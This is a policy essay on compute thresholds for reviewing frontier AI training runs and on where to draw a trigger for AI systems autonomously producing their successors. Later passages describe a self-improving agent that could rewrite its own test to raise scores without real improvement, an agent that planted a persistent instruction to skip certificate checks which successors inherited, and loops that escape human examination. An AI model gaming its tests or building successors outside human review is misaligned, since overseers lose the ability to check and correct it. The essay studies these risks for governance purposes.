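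An error of that size matters when k is 10. If the true baseline is 10^26 and the regulator believes it is 3 × 10^26, a twentyfold jump looks like less than sevenfold and does not set off the trigger. Developers could report their compute confidentially to a regulator, which would then publish only the current threshold. Anyone could work out the size of the largest run from it, but not who had trained the model. The regulator would also need a counting rule for numerical precision. Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch's figures are not adjusted for this. A company that switches to lower precision can therefore report a much larger run without a matching gain in the model's ability.

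Suppose a newcomer whose largest model used 10^24 FLOP now plans a run of 10^26. This is a hundredfold jump for the company but only about a tenth of the frontier baseline, so it doesn't trigger a review. Other companies have already learned what models of this size can do, but a control review also covers whether this developer can correct and stop the model, and it has never handled one like it. A second multiple, measured against the developer's own largest run, would cover this case. It would need a minimum size, such as the European threshold, to exempt university groups that go from tiny models to small ones.

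The developer's own baseline might also have been more useful for Anthropic's postponed model. Nesov, a forum commenter, guesses that the model will need about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is only 1.6 times GPT-6 Astra's figure, so no plausible multiple of the frontier would have required a review. He guesses that Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.0 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If both guesses are right, the new model needs five times as much compute as Fable 5.0, and a trigger set at four times the company's own baseline would have required a review.

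Finally, every approved run raises the baseline. Three approvals for tenfold increases permit a thousandfold increase in total, yet each review may compare the new model only with the last one. Only the first company to reach a new scale has to undergo review, so a rival with worse security can follow at the same size without one. Approval should therefore raise the baseline only for the developer that passed, at least until reviewers know that the precautions at that scale are routine. A lower, fixed threshold would keep runs at older sizes subject to review as the frontier advances.

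The baseline can also mislead if it mixes different kinds of AI. According to Epoch AI, in 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go, with over ten times the compute of any earlier model. A tenfold trigger would have flagged a harmless game player. Worse, because those models raised the baseline, the trigger would then have missed GPT-3 in 2020, which used roughly a hundred times the compute of the previous GPT model but not much more than AlphaGo Zero. A separate baseline for general-purpose models would have avoided both errors.

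### Effective compute and the companies' step rules

Companies tried relative triggers before any legislature did, and they measured the steps in effective compute. This is training compute adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

To find the multiplier, researchers work out how much compute an older reference training method would need to match the new model's loss. If the older method would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the multiplier is 3.

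In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, that December, called for tests at every twofold increase. In 2024, Google DeepMind said it aimed to test at every sixfold increase. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and better methods contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Models would then reach Anthropic's fourfold threshold about every seven months and OpenAI's twofold threshold about every three. They would reach a tenfold threshold on raw compute much less often.

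Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is that loss covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, ability at a constant loss still rises about half as fast as the overall trend. A multiplier based on loss would miss all of that improvement.

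Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 20, a model that splits it into 20 tokens averages 1.0 and one that splits it into 25 averages 0.8, though both predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead fixes this problem. Developers would still have to agree on a common test text and trust one another not to worsen a model's score deliberately. A commenter on the same post thinks such manipulation would be easy.

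Both companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold step but made it one of two signs that a model was notably more capable, alongside six months of accumulated improvements after pre-training. The February 2026 version relies instead on risk reports every three to six months. OpenAI dropped its twofold step in 2025 and now relies on its High and Critical capability levels.

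Pachocki's proposal would bring back something like a step rule, this time across the industry. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan welcomes the shared data but worries that limiting pre-training alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring with a measure of how much of the development work AI systems do themselves.

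## What a compute line misses

Raw compute doesn't account for better algorithms, so companies adjusted their step rules to include them. The legal thresholds have no such adjustment. Developers can also make a model more capable without more training compute by letting the finished model compute for longer on each question, adding a short stage of reinforcement learning, or training a small model on a larger one's answers.

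### Better algorithms and better data

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Three years after a model is trained with 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, a developer could build an equally capable one with a twenty-seventh of the compute, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Threefold was the central estimate of a 2024 study that covered only pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, puts the rate at about tenfold a year when it includes the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference to an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP:

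| Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 |

At the tenfold rate, about 130 A100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed could finish the training in a week. At the fiftyfold rate, one chip could do it in the same time, which is hard to believe. Rates that high may have held for one unusual year, but they can't have lasted for three.

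The estimates differ so much because the data are thin. Researchers usually pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast that minimum fell. There may be only a handful of such models, and developers often keep their compute secret. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold drop repeated every month, the compute needed would fall 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year. Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a central estimate of tenfold a year, with individual results from 2 to 400. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high number in a similar way, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of only 2 to 6.

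What these rates measure is also unclear. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. To do equally well, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 might therefore come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, which developers gained by building bigger models. If so, small models have improved less than the table implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions extend to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains much of the remaining progress, since models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

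It seems safe to assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, and tenfold is a reasonable guess. Even at the slowest rate in the table, an ability that now needs compute just above the European threshold would need about an eighth of that in three years.

### Why falling prices are a different measure

A larger number that often comes up in the same discussions is the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI in September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later,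 it cost 0.04 cents.

This is the price of running a finished model, and it can fall with no change in the compute needed to train one. Cheaper chips and competition both lower it. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, which may be why the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Training choices can also lower the price. A model with half the parameters and twice the training tokens takes the same training compute by the formula given earlier, but generating each token costs about half as much.

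*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that prices for a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms, after dividing out cheaper hardware and looking only at models with downloadable weights to limit the effect of competition. The measured decline also depends on what the buyer is paying for. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds that an index of posted prices, adjusted for quality, fell by only about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens.

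The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't belong in the table above. It is indirectly relevant to compute lines, because lower running costs make it easier to compensate for a small model by running it longer.

### More computation at the time of use

A model can use more computation on a question by reasoning longer before it answers, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked, which is usually obvious for a task such as breaking into a computer.

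Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, found that using 100 times as much computation often raises a reasoning model's score from about 20% to about 80% on benchmarks, including versions of AIME, a mathematics competition. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use the extra computation to match one trained with 10^26.

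Using extra computation to answer a question adds a cost to every answer. A company with millions of users would probably rather train a better model, but an attacker who needs one working exploit may be happy to pay. The developer cannot know in advance which users will do this. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), neither the EU's AI Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to computation at the time of use.

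### Reinforcement learning after the main training

Until recently, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods produced models that reason at length. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the newer kind. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

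Including reinforcement learning in the total, as California does, would have changed little at that point. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and another 1% of reinforcement learning would total about 9.1 × 10^24. That is still below the European line, though the model might perform like an older one with ten times as much compute.

Ord thinks the phase in which reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute is nearly over. A developer needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to get the same gain as from 100 times more compute when running the model. Developers could make such increases only because they had started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in it makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large, which a compute line will capture. xAI's launch presentation for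 Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached this point in July 2025.

But Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, even with reinforcement learning included. If that is right, most of the models a leading developer released that year were not "frontier models" under the American state laws.

### Distillation

In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many questions, often showing its reasoning, and a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. The student learns methods from worked examples instead of having to discover them by trial and error. Counting only the student's compute leaves out all the compute used for the teacher.

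The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used its reasoning model R1 to teach several smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores:

| Model | Parameters used per token | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

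The smallest student kept most of the teacher's skill at competition mathematics but did little better than guessing on the science exam, where each question has four options. About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough for this kind of training. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP on top of its original pre-training, roughly one five-thousandth of Epoch AI's compute estimate for R1.

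Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it acknowledges is patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and for narrow ones by far more. It thinks it unlikely that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher would keep the same broad abilities. This is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous ability can be narrow. For example, a model can be good at finding flaws in one kind of industrial software without knowing much biology.

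Distillation is also one reason abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. A compute threshold set to catch the first models with some ability may miss many of the models that have it a year later.

### Legal gaps and modified models

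Pistillo and Villalobos wrote when the federal order was still in force. They identify four techniques that could leave a capable model below a legal line, and propose a remedy for each:

| Technique | Gap in the rules | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy fine-tuning | The federal order did not state whether fine-tuning counted | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
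| Reusing a model, including distillation | Neither law made clear how much of the first model's compute counts | Allow for a saving of up to about tenfold |
| Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again | Both the smaller and the larger model can stay below the line | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% |
| More computation at use | Neither law counted it | Take it into account, using estimates of how much training it replaces |

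The 15% figure comes from a scaling law, under which raising training compute by 14.4% lowers a model's loss by about 2%. A smaller improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pistillo and Villalobos don't want regulators to track every minor change. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face platform already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

For distillation, a regulator could multiply the student model's compute by up to ten, so that 2 × 10^24 FLOP might count as 2 × 10^25. But the savings vary widely, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. A fixed multiplier would be easy to apply but often wrong, while a tailored one would require officials to estimate the student's ability, which they could test directly instead.

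The European Commission also uses a fraction of the original compute, but a larger one. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the guidelines treat a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

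For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore modify Llama with more compute than the EU's threshold for an entirely new model and still stay under the one-third limit. The 15% rule would apply from 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither rule would have covered the early reasoning methods, which achieved large gains with about 1% of the compute.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's analysis, considers a student model trained just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by a teacher model above it. Fenwick notes that this way of avoiding the threshold may fail, because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model using benchmarks and other technical tools. The American state laws, however, define a frontier model by compute alone.

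### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected to compute thresholds before most of this evidence existed. The case that Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes can be set out in four premises:

1. A compute threshold makes sense only if models become riskier at around some amount of compute.
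2. The relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.
3. Many techniques make a model much more capable without adding to its training compute.
4. People overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators cannot choose the right number in advance.

Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk.

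The second and third premises look stronger now than they did in 2024. GPT-5 outperformed a model with more training compute, and reasoning methods cut the compute needed roughly tenfold within months of Hooker's essay. The fourth also holds up fairly well, since even OpenAI can predict a model's loss much better than its abilities.

The first premise of Hooker's argument is the weak one, because a line that serves only as a first filter doesn't need to mark a jump in risk. The argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that treats models below the line as safe than against one that uses the line to decide which models to look at first.

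Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on the essay, suggests thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting operations, rather than asking governments to abandon thresholds altogether. It also warns that thresholds could draw AI safety staff away from harms already happening.

### Which replies hold up

Defenders of compute as an initial filter expect new dangers to appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued this when GPT-4 was current, on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI judged Critical, fits the argument because it has the highest known compute estimate and exceeds every legal compute threshold. GPT-5 and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fit less well.

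Training compute therefore still works as a filter, but only if the line is well below the frontier. On this evidence, 10^25 is a safer choice than 10^26, provided that crossing it triggers light duties. A low compute total cannot count as clearance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more generally that compute is too poor a proxy for risk to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

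Revising the line is a weaker reply than it sounds, because lowering it and raising it both create problems. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a regulator would have to lower the line from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP in three years to keep catching the same ability, and many universities could reach that level. Kumar and Manning already worry that a fixed line will strain governments' capacity, and a falling one would cover far more models. Raising the line with the frontier keeps the number of models manageable, but it exempts models as dangerous as ones that once needed review. Efficiency estimates are also so uncertain that an official would have little basis for choosing between a twofold and a fiftyfold yearly correction. Regular revision is still worthwhile for controlling the workload, but it doesn't resolve Hooker's objection.

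Counting compute at the time of use seems the least workable of the replies. The same weights may answer a short question in one place and run for days as an agent in another, and the developer learns which only after release, if at all. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use models, and found that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But that readiness depends on the operator cooperating, and none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state. The original developer also cannot monitor or restrict use by someone who has downloaded the weights.

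A more practical response is to give evaluators a large computing budget, so they can measure what a model does when it can reason for a long time or try a task hundreds of times. Evaluators then set the amount of computation for the test, and nobody has to forecast how much customers will use. A review of a large model could also include an attempt to distill its most worrying abilities into a small one, to estimate how long those abilities are likely to remain limited to models above the compute threshold.

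The evidence best supports adding other measures to compute thresholds, which Hooker and many defenders of thresholds accept. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because the two supplement each other. Capability tests can catch an efficient or distilled model that falls below a compute threshold, while planned compute lets a regulator act before there is a model to test.

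## AI systems that produce their successors: definitions and lines

The main process trigger applies when AI systems take over the work of building the next AI system. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". The usual name for this today is recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes it as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates an even better one, and so on.

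This definition is hard to use in a rule because nobody can confirm the "and so on" until several rounds have passed, and a control review should come before the first. The trigger therefore has to describe a single round, in which AI systems produce one successor by themselves. The rule must also define what counts as a successor and how much people can do before its production is no longer autonomous.

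### What counts as a successor

A successor system is a new or materially changed AI system meant to replace or surpass the one that helped make it. The changes can be to the architecture, the training process, the weights, or the software around a fixed model.

AI systems have helped design neural network architectures for years. In neural architecture search, a program proposes many network designs, tests them and uses the scores to propose better ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as an example of what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called weak recursive self-improvement, because the search stays within a framework that people have fixed and its gains shrink over time. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system also gets better at improving itself.

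The training process includes the data, the learning method, the rewards and the code that runs on the chips. A change to any of these affects every model that a company later trains in the same way, and may not be obvious from the finished weights. New weights are the clearest kind of successor. An agent with access to a data centre could start and manage a training run much as an engineer does.

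The software around a model, often called its scaffold or harness, consists of its instructions, tools, memory and working routines. Changing even part of it can improve performance. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simulated robot agent could edit only the text that its underlying model read. In five separate runs, the agent passed 18 to 42 more of 99 unfamiliar trials with the edited text than with the original. The experiment did not establish that these gains were safe.

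The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers improvements to a system's "architecture, training process, or underlying code" that make it meaningfully more capable. This includes most cases, but a company could argue that plain-English instructions in a system's scaffold are not code. Naming the scaffold explicitly would be safer.

"Materially changed" also needs a definition, because developers adjust scaffolds all the time. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) separates small adjustments, such as the number of times an agent retries a task, from changes to how the agent works, such as a new tool for editing files. A rule could use that distinction and add a test of results, so that a scaffold change counts as material if it clearly raises the system's scores on tasks not used to develop the system.

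### How much of the work AI does

Building a successor involves several jobs, and AI systems can take over some of them long before others. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, divide a round of improvement into diagnosing a weakness, proposing changes, evaluating them and putting the accepted ones into effect. With the choice of an overall aim added, the jobs can be arranged into three rough degrees of automation:

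| Degree | What AI systems do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI helps | Write code or carry out single steps | Choose the aim and the changes, direct the work, judge the results |
| AI does most of the work under direction | Plan and run experiments towards a given aim | Choose the aim, judge the results, decide which changes to keep |
| AI closes the loop | Find weaknesses, choose and make changes, test them, keep the best version | Perhaps set an overall aim and limits |

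The leading companies are now around the middle degree. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models as largely automated, with AI systems running experiments that humans direct. At Anthropic, people still set the goals in engineering but often leave the method to Claude, and "closing the loop" remains a possible future stage.

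The degree of automation varies between tasks within a company, though. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model whose developers tried to rate their own work on a five-level scale. Nine contributors each rated 11 kinds of task, and their ratings ranged from level 2, where AI follows a procedure that people have specified, to level 4, where it plans and carries out the work within aims that people have set. They concluded that autonomy is better described task by task. This suggests that a trigger should name the tasks that matter instead of depending on whether a company's research is "automated".

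### Where autonomous generation begins

Published definitions differ on how much human involvement they allow. Anthropic's definition requires an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) requires the system to propose, implement, evaluate and integrate the changes "without human involvement". Pu and colleagues allow human approval. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position, requiring only that human direction be limited, but it also requires anyone using the term to specify how much humans are involved and where.

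The strict definitions, which require that no human be involved, are too easy to avoid to use as a trigger. A company could avoid them by having an employee press "approve" before each new version. A definition that counts any AI assistance is too broad, since almost every new model would meet it.

The most useful place to draw the line is probably the decision about which version to keep. By this definition, autonomous generation of a successor begins when AI systems choose the changes, make them and decide which version to keep, and no person examines that version before it is used or helps to build the next one. This can happen even if people set the aim and the budget and can switch everything off. For example, if a team asks for a higher score on Friday and finds a much better system on Monday, after forty rounds of changes, the team's approval on Monday covers at most one of the forty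 versions.

To count as having examined a version, a person should know what changed and why, have time to test the result, and be free to reject it. An engineer who reads a summary written by the same AI system and accepts every proposal does not meet this definition.

The review should come earlier, when a company plans to give AI systems this authority. Authority is easier to check than a model's ability to use it, because someone has to grant the permissions to start a large training run, alter the main code and replace the model that other agents use. The company's access records will show which people or AI systems hold those permissions.

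*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) proposes classifying such systems by whether the improving mechanism is part of the agent and whether the standard for judging improvement lies outside it. The second question matters greatly to a review. A system that keeps whichever successor passes a test written and protected by people is less worrying than one that can also rewrite the test, because a system that rewrites its test could produce higher scores without any real improvement.

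### The argument for this trigger

The case for a review at this point rests on three premises:

1. If better AI systems are also better at building AI, each generation may arrive sooner than the last.
2. A successor may inherit the errors and wrong aims of the system that made it.
3. People may not be able to check successors as quickly as AI systems produce them.

If all three are right, people should examine the process before they stop examining each version, because catching up later may be much harder.

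If one generation takes 24 weeks to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the next two will take 12 and 6 weeks. A six-week review is a modest delay for the first generation, but by the third it takes as long as building the model, and the company will be under pressure to shorten it.

The evidence for such acceleration is incomplete. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the research, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no demonstration of reliably accelerating improvement, and points out that repeated optimisation isn't recursive by itself. Speeding up one part of a process also leaves the other parts to limit the total, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law:

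overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes 90% of the work 20 times faster, the whole process becomes about 7 times faster, and speeding up that 90% further can't make the whole process more than 10 times faster. This limit is a good reason to doubt a sudden explosion while people still do some of the work. It also gives companies a reason to automate whatever people still do, including the checking.

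Direct evidence supports the second premise, though it comes from a small system. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with Hyperagents, in which one agent modifies both another agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The researchers planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, which don't prove a website's identity. To do well on these tasks, the agent added a permanent instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

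In that case the flaw was deliberate and was written into a readable instruction that someone could have deleted. A wrong aim in a model's weights would be much harder to find. Anthropic thinks the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, but that capable, well-aligned models could also find better alignment methods. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Even a small risk adds up over generations. If each generation has an independent 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such flaw within ten generations is about 40%.

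The third premise already has some support. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which has added an automated reviewer based on Claude. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Automated checking helps, but a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may share its blind spots.

The argument depends less on the first premise than on the other two. If people check less than they used to and flaws persist, a long line of successors is a problem even if each takes as long to build as the last. So someone who dismisses the idea of an intelligence explosion can still have a reason to want this review.

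### What is the "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what exactly the "self" in self-improvement is. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot currently produce equally good feedback for every layer of its own design, so each automated loop depends on a particular signal that replaces human judgement. Programming supplies such a signal because tests can show whether code works, but choosing a promising research question does not. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces noise instead of a better sound.

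Salvaggio supports this with a study from the summer of 2026, in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the necessary software, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. The study is fairly good evidence against a closed loop with those agents, but weaker evidence about later ones, because models have been improving quickly and much of AI development consists of small, testable changes.

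*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense, meaning that the process refers back to itself. A whole laboratory of agents, test programs, computers and people can do the improving, so it need not be one program rewriting its own code. A legal definition can avoid the word "self" by naming the old system, the new one and the jobs that AI did in developing the new one.

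Salvaggio's question is still useful because it points to the signal that has replaced a person's judgement. Reviewers can ask what that signal measures, who can alter it, and what it would miss. The microphone comparison is a weaker argument against a trigger than against predictions of runaway progress, because a control review should also catch a loop that steadily degrades a system while its own scores go up.

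Another objection is that people are still too involved for any of this to matter yet. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes an interviewee named Yang, who doesn't regard current practice as genuine recursive self-improvement because humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve and developers have to check its work line by line. This is a sound reason not to declare that the trigger has been met, but it doesn't justify leaving the line undrawn, because companies are trying to automate both the choice of what to improve and the checking.

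The hardest objection to answer is that there may be no clear moment to act. The Institute for Security and Technology expects recursive self-improvement to emerge from many compounding changes to models, tools and the ways agents work together, not from a single breakthrough. Tying the trigger to a grant of authority only partly helps, because a company may never make one large decision to hand over selection. It may instead let reviewers check fewer and fewer versions until they check hardly any. A rule would therefore need to set a minimum, such as having a person examine every version that becomes the basis for a new training run.

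### Four cases

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to write candidate algorithms, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) reports that Google applied it to data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. It found a faster way to do one common calculation in training, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An AI system had therefore improved the process used to make its successors. But people had chosen the problem and the way of scoring solutions, and the result was a single component that engineers could inspect. This is the middle degree of automation, applied to a small part of the work, and it would take about seventy such gains to halve the training time.

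GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is closer to the line because the product was a whole model. OpenAI said that early versions had played an important part in creating the model, including monitoring and debugging its training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes the announcement, which also described Codex as accelerating research projects that had taken months or years across the company. However, OpenAI's researchers were running those projects. The same work would have crossed the line, possibly without the early versions having any extra ability, if they had been free to change the training run and select the final weights with no one examining their choices.

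The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the weights of its underlying model stay fixed, does cross this line. In each round, an agent studies records of its failures, chooses a change and edits its own code to produce a "child". If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the program picks later parents. Li and colleagues report that after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original.

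In a control experiment, a fixed agent designed all the new agents, so improved ones never became designers, and the best score was 39%. The last 11 points therefore seem to have come from letting improved agents do the improving. The gains were also fairly general, since the best agent from this test scored 28.9% on a separate set of programming problems, about double the original agent's 14.2%. Self-modification was unreliable, however, and only about half of the children kept the basic ability to edit code.

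People designed the archive, the tests and the isolated environment, and the agents could not alter the outer loop. But the agents chose and made the changes, and an automatic rule decided which versions to keep. By the definition above, this is autonomous generation of a successor, but halting a small academic experiment on an old model would be a false alarm. The trigger therefore needs a minimum threshold, which could be that the underlying model exceeds a compute line or that the agents have access to systems outside a test environment. The same design built around a company's strongest model would then require a review.

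Training on another model's data is the easiest case to misclassify. DeepSeek's small models learned from answers written by its larger R1 model, but R1 did not decide to create them, and DeepSeek did not intend them to surpass it. They are not successors in the sense used here. If a company has a model write and grade the training data for its replacement, the replacement is a successor, but its production becomes autonomous only when people stop choosing the method and examining the result.

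A model can pass traits to a successor even if it did not build that successor autonomously. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student model could pick up a teacher model's preference from lists of numbers with no visible connection to it, provided that both started from the same base model. Evaluators testing a model trained on another model's output should therefore know which model produced that data, whether or not the trigger applies.

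### The lines people have drawn

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a set of red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line covers both exact copies and the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.

Read literally, the wording is very broad. "Able to" covers what a system could do, so a model might cross the line without doing anything. "And assistance" means that people must take part as well as give permission. The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably improved itself with approval but little assistance. The line is probably too blunt as a prohibition, but its central idea, explicit approval for systems of similar or greater ability, could easily become a trigger.

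The Institute for Security and Technology began its own attempt to draw a line in 2026. In the first article, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to separate routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Asking about configurations seems right, because the same model can be harmless or worrying depending on what it is allowed to change.

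Thirty-five Chinese researchers published a more detailed scale in September 2026, in a paper called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the scale's five levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that humans have designed, and at Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Level 3 it also controls which experience it learns from, and at Level 4 it manages its own adaptation once people are using it. A Level 5 system can change the method it uses to make improvements. The researchers classified 491 existing papers and put about three quarters of them at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5.

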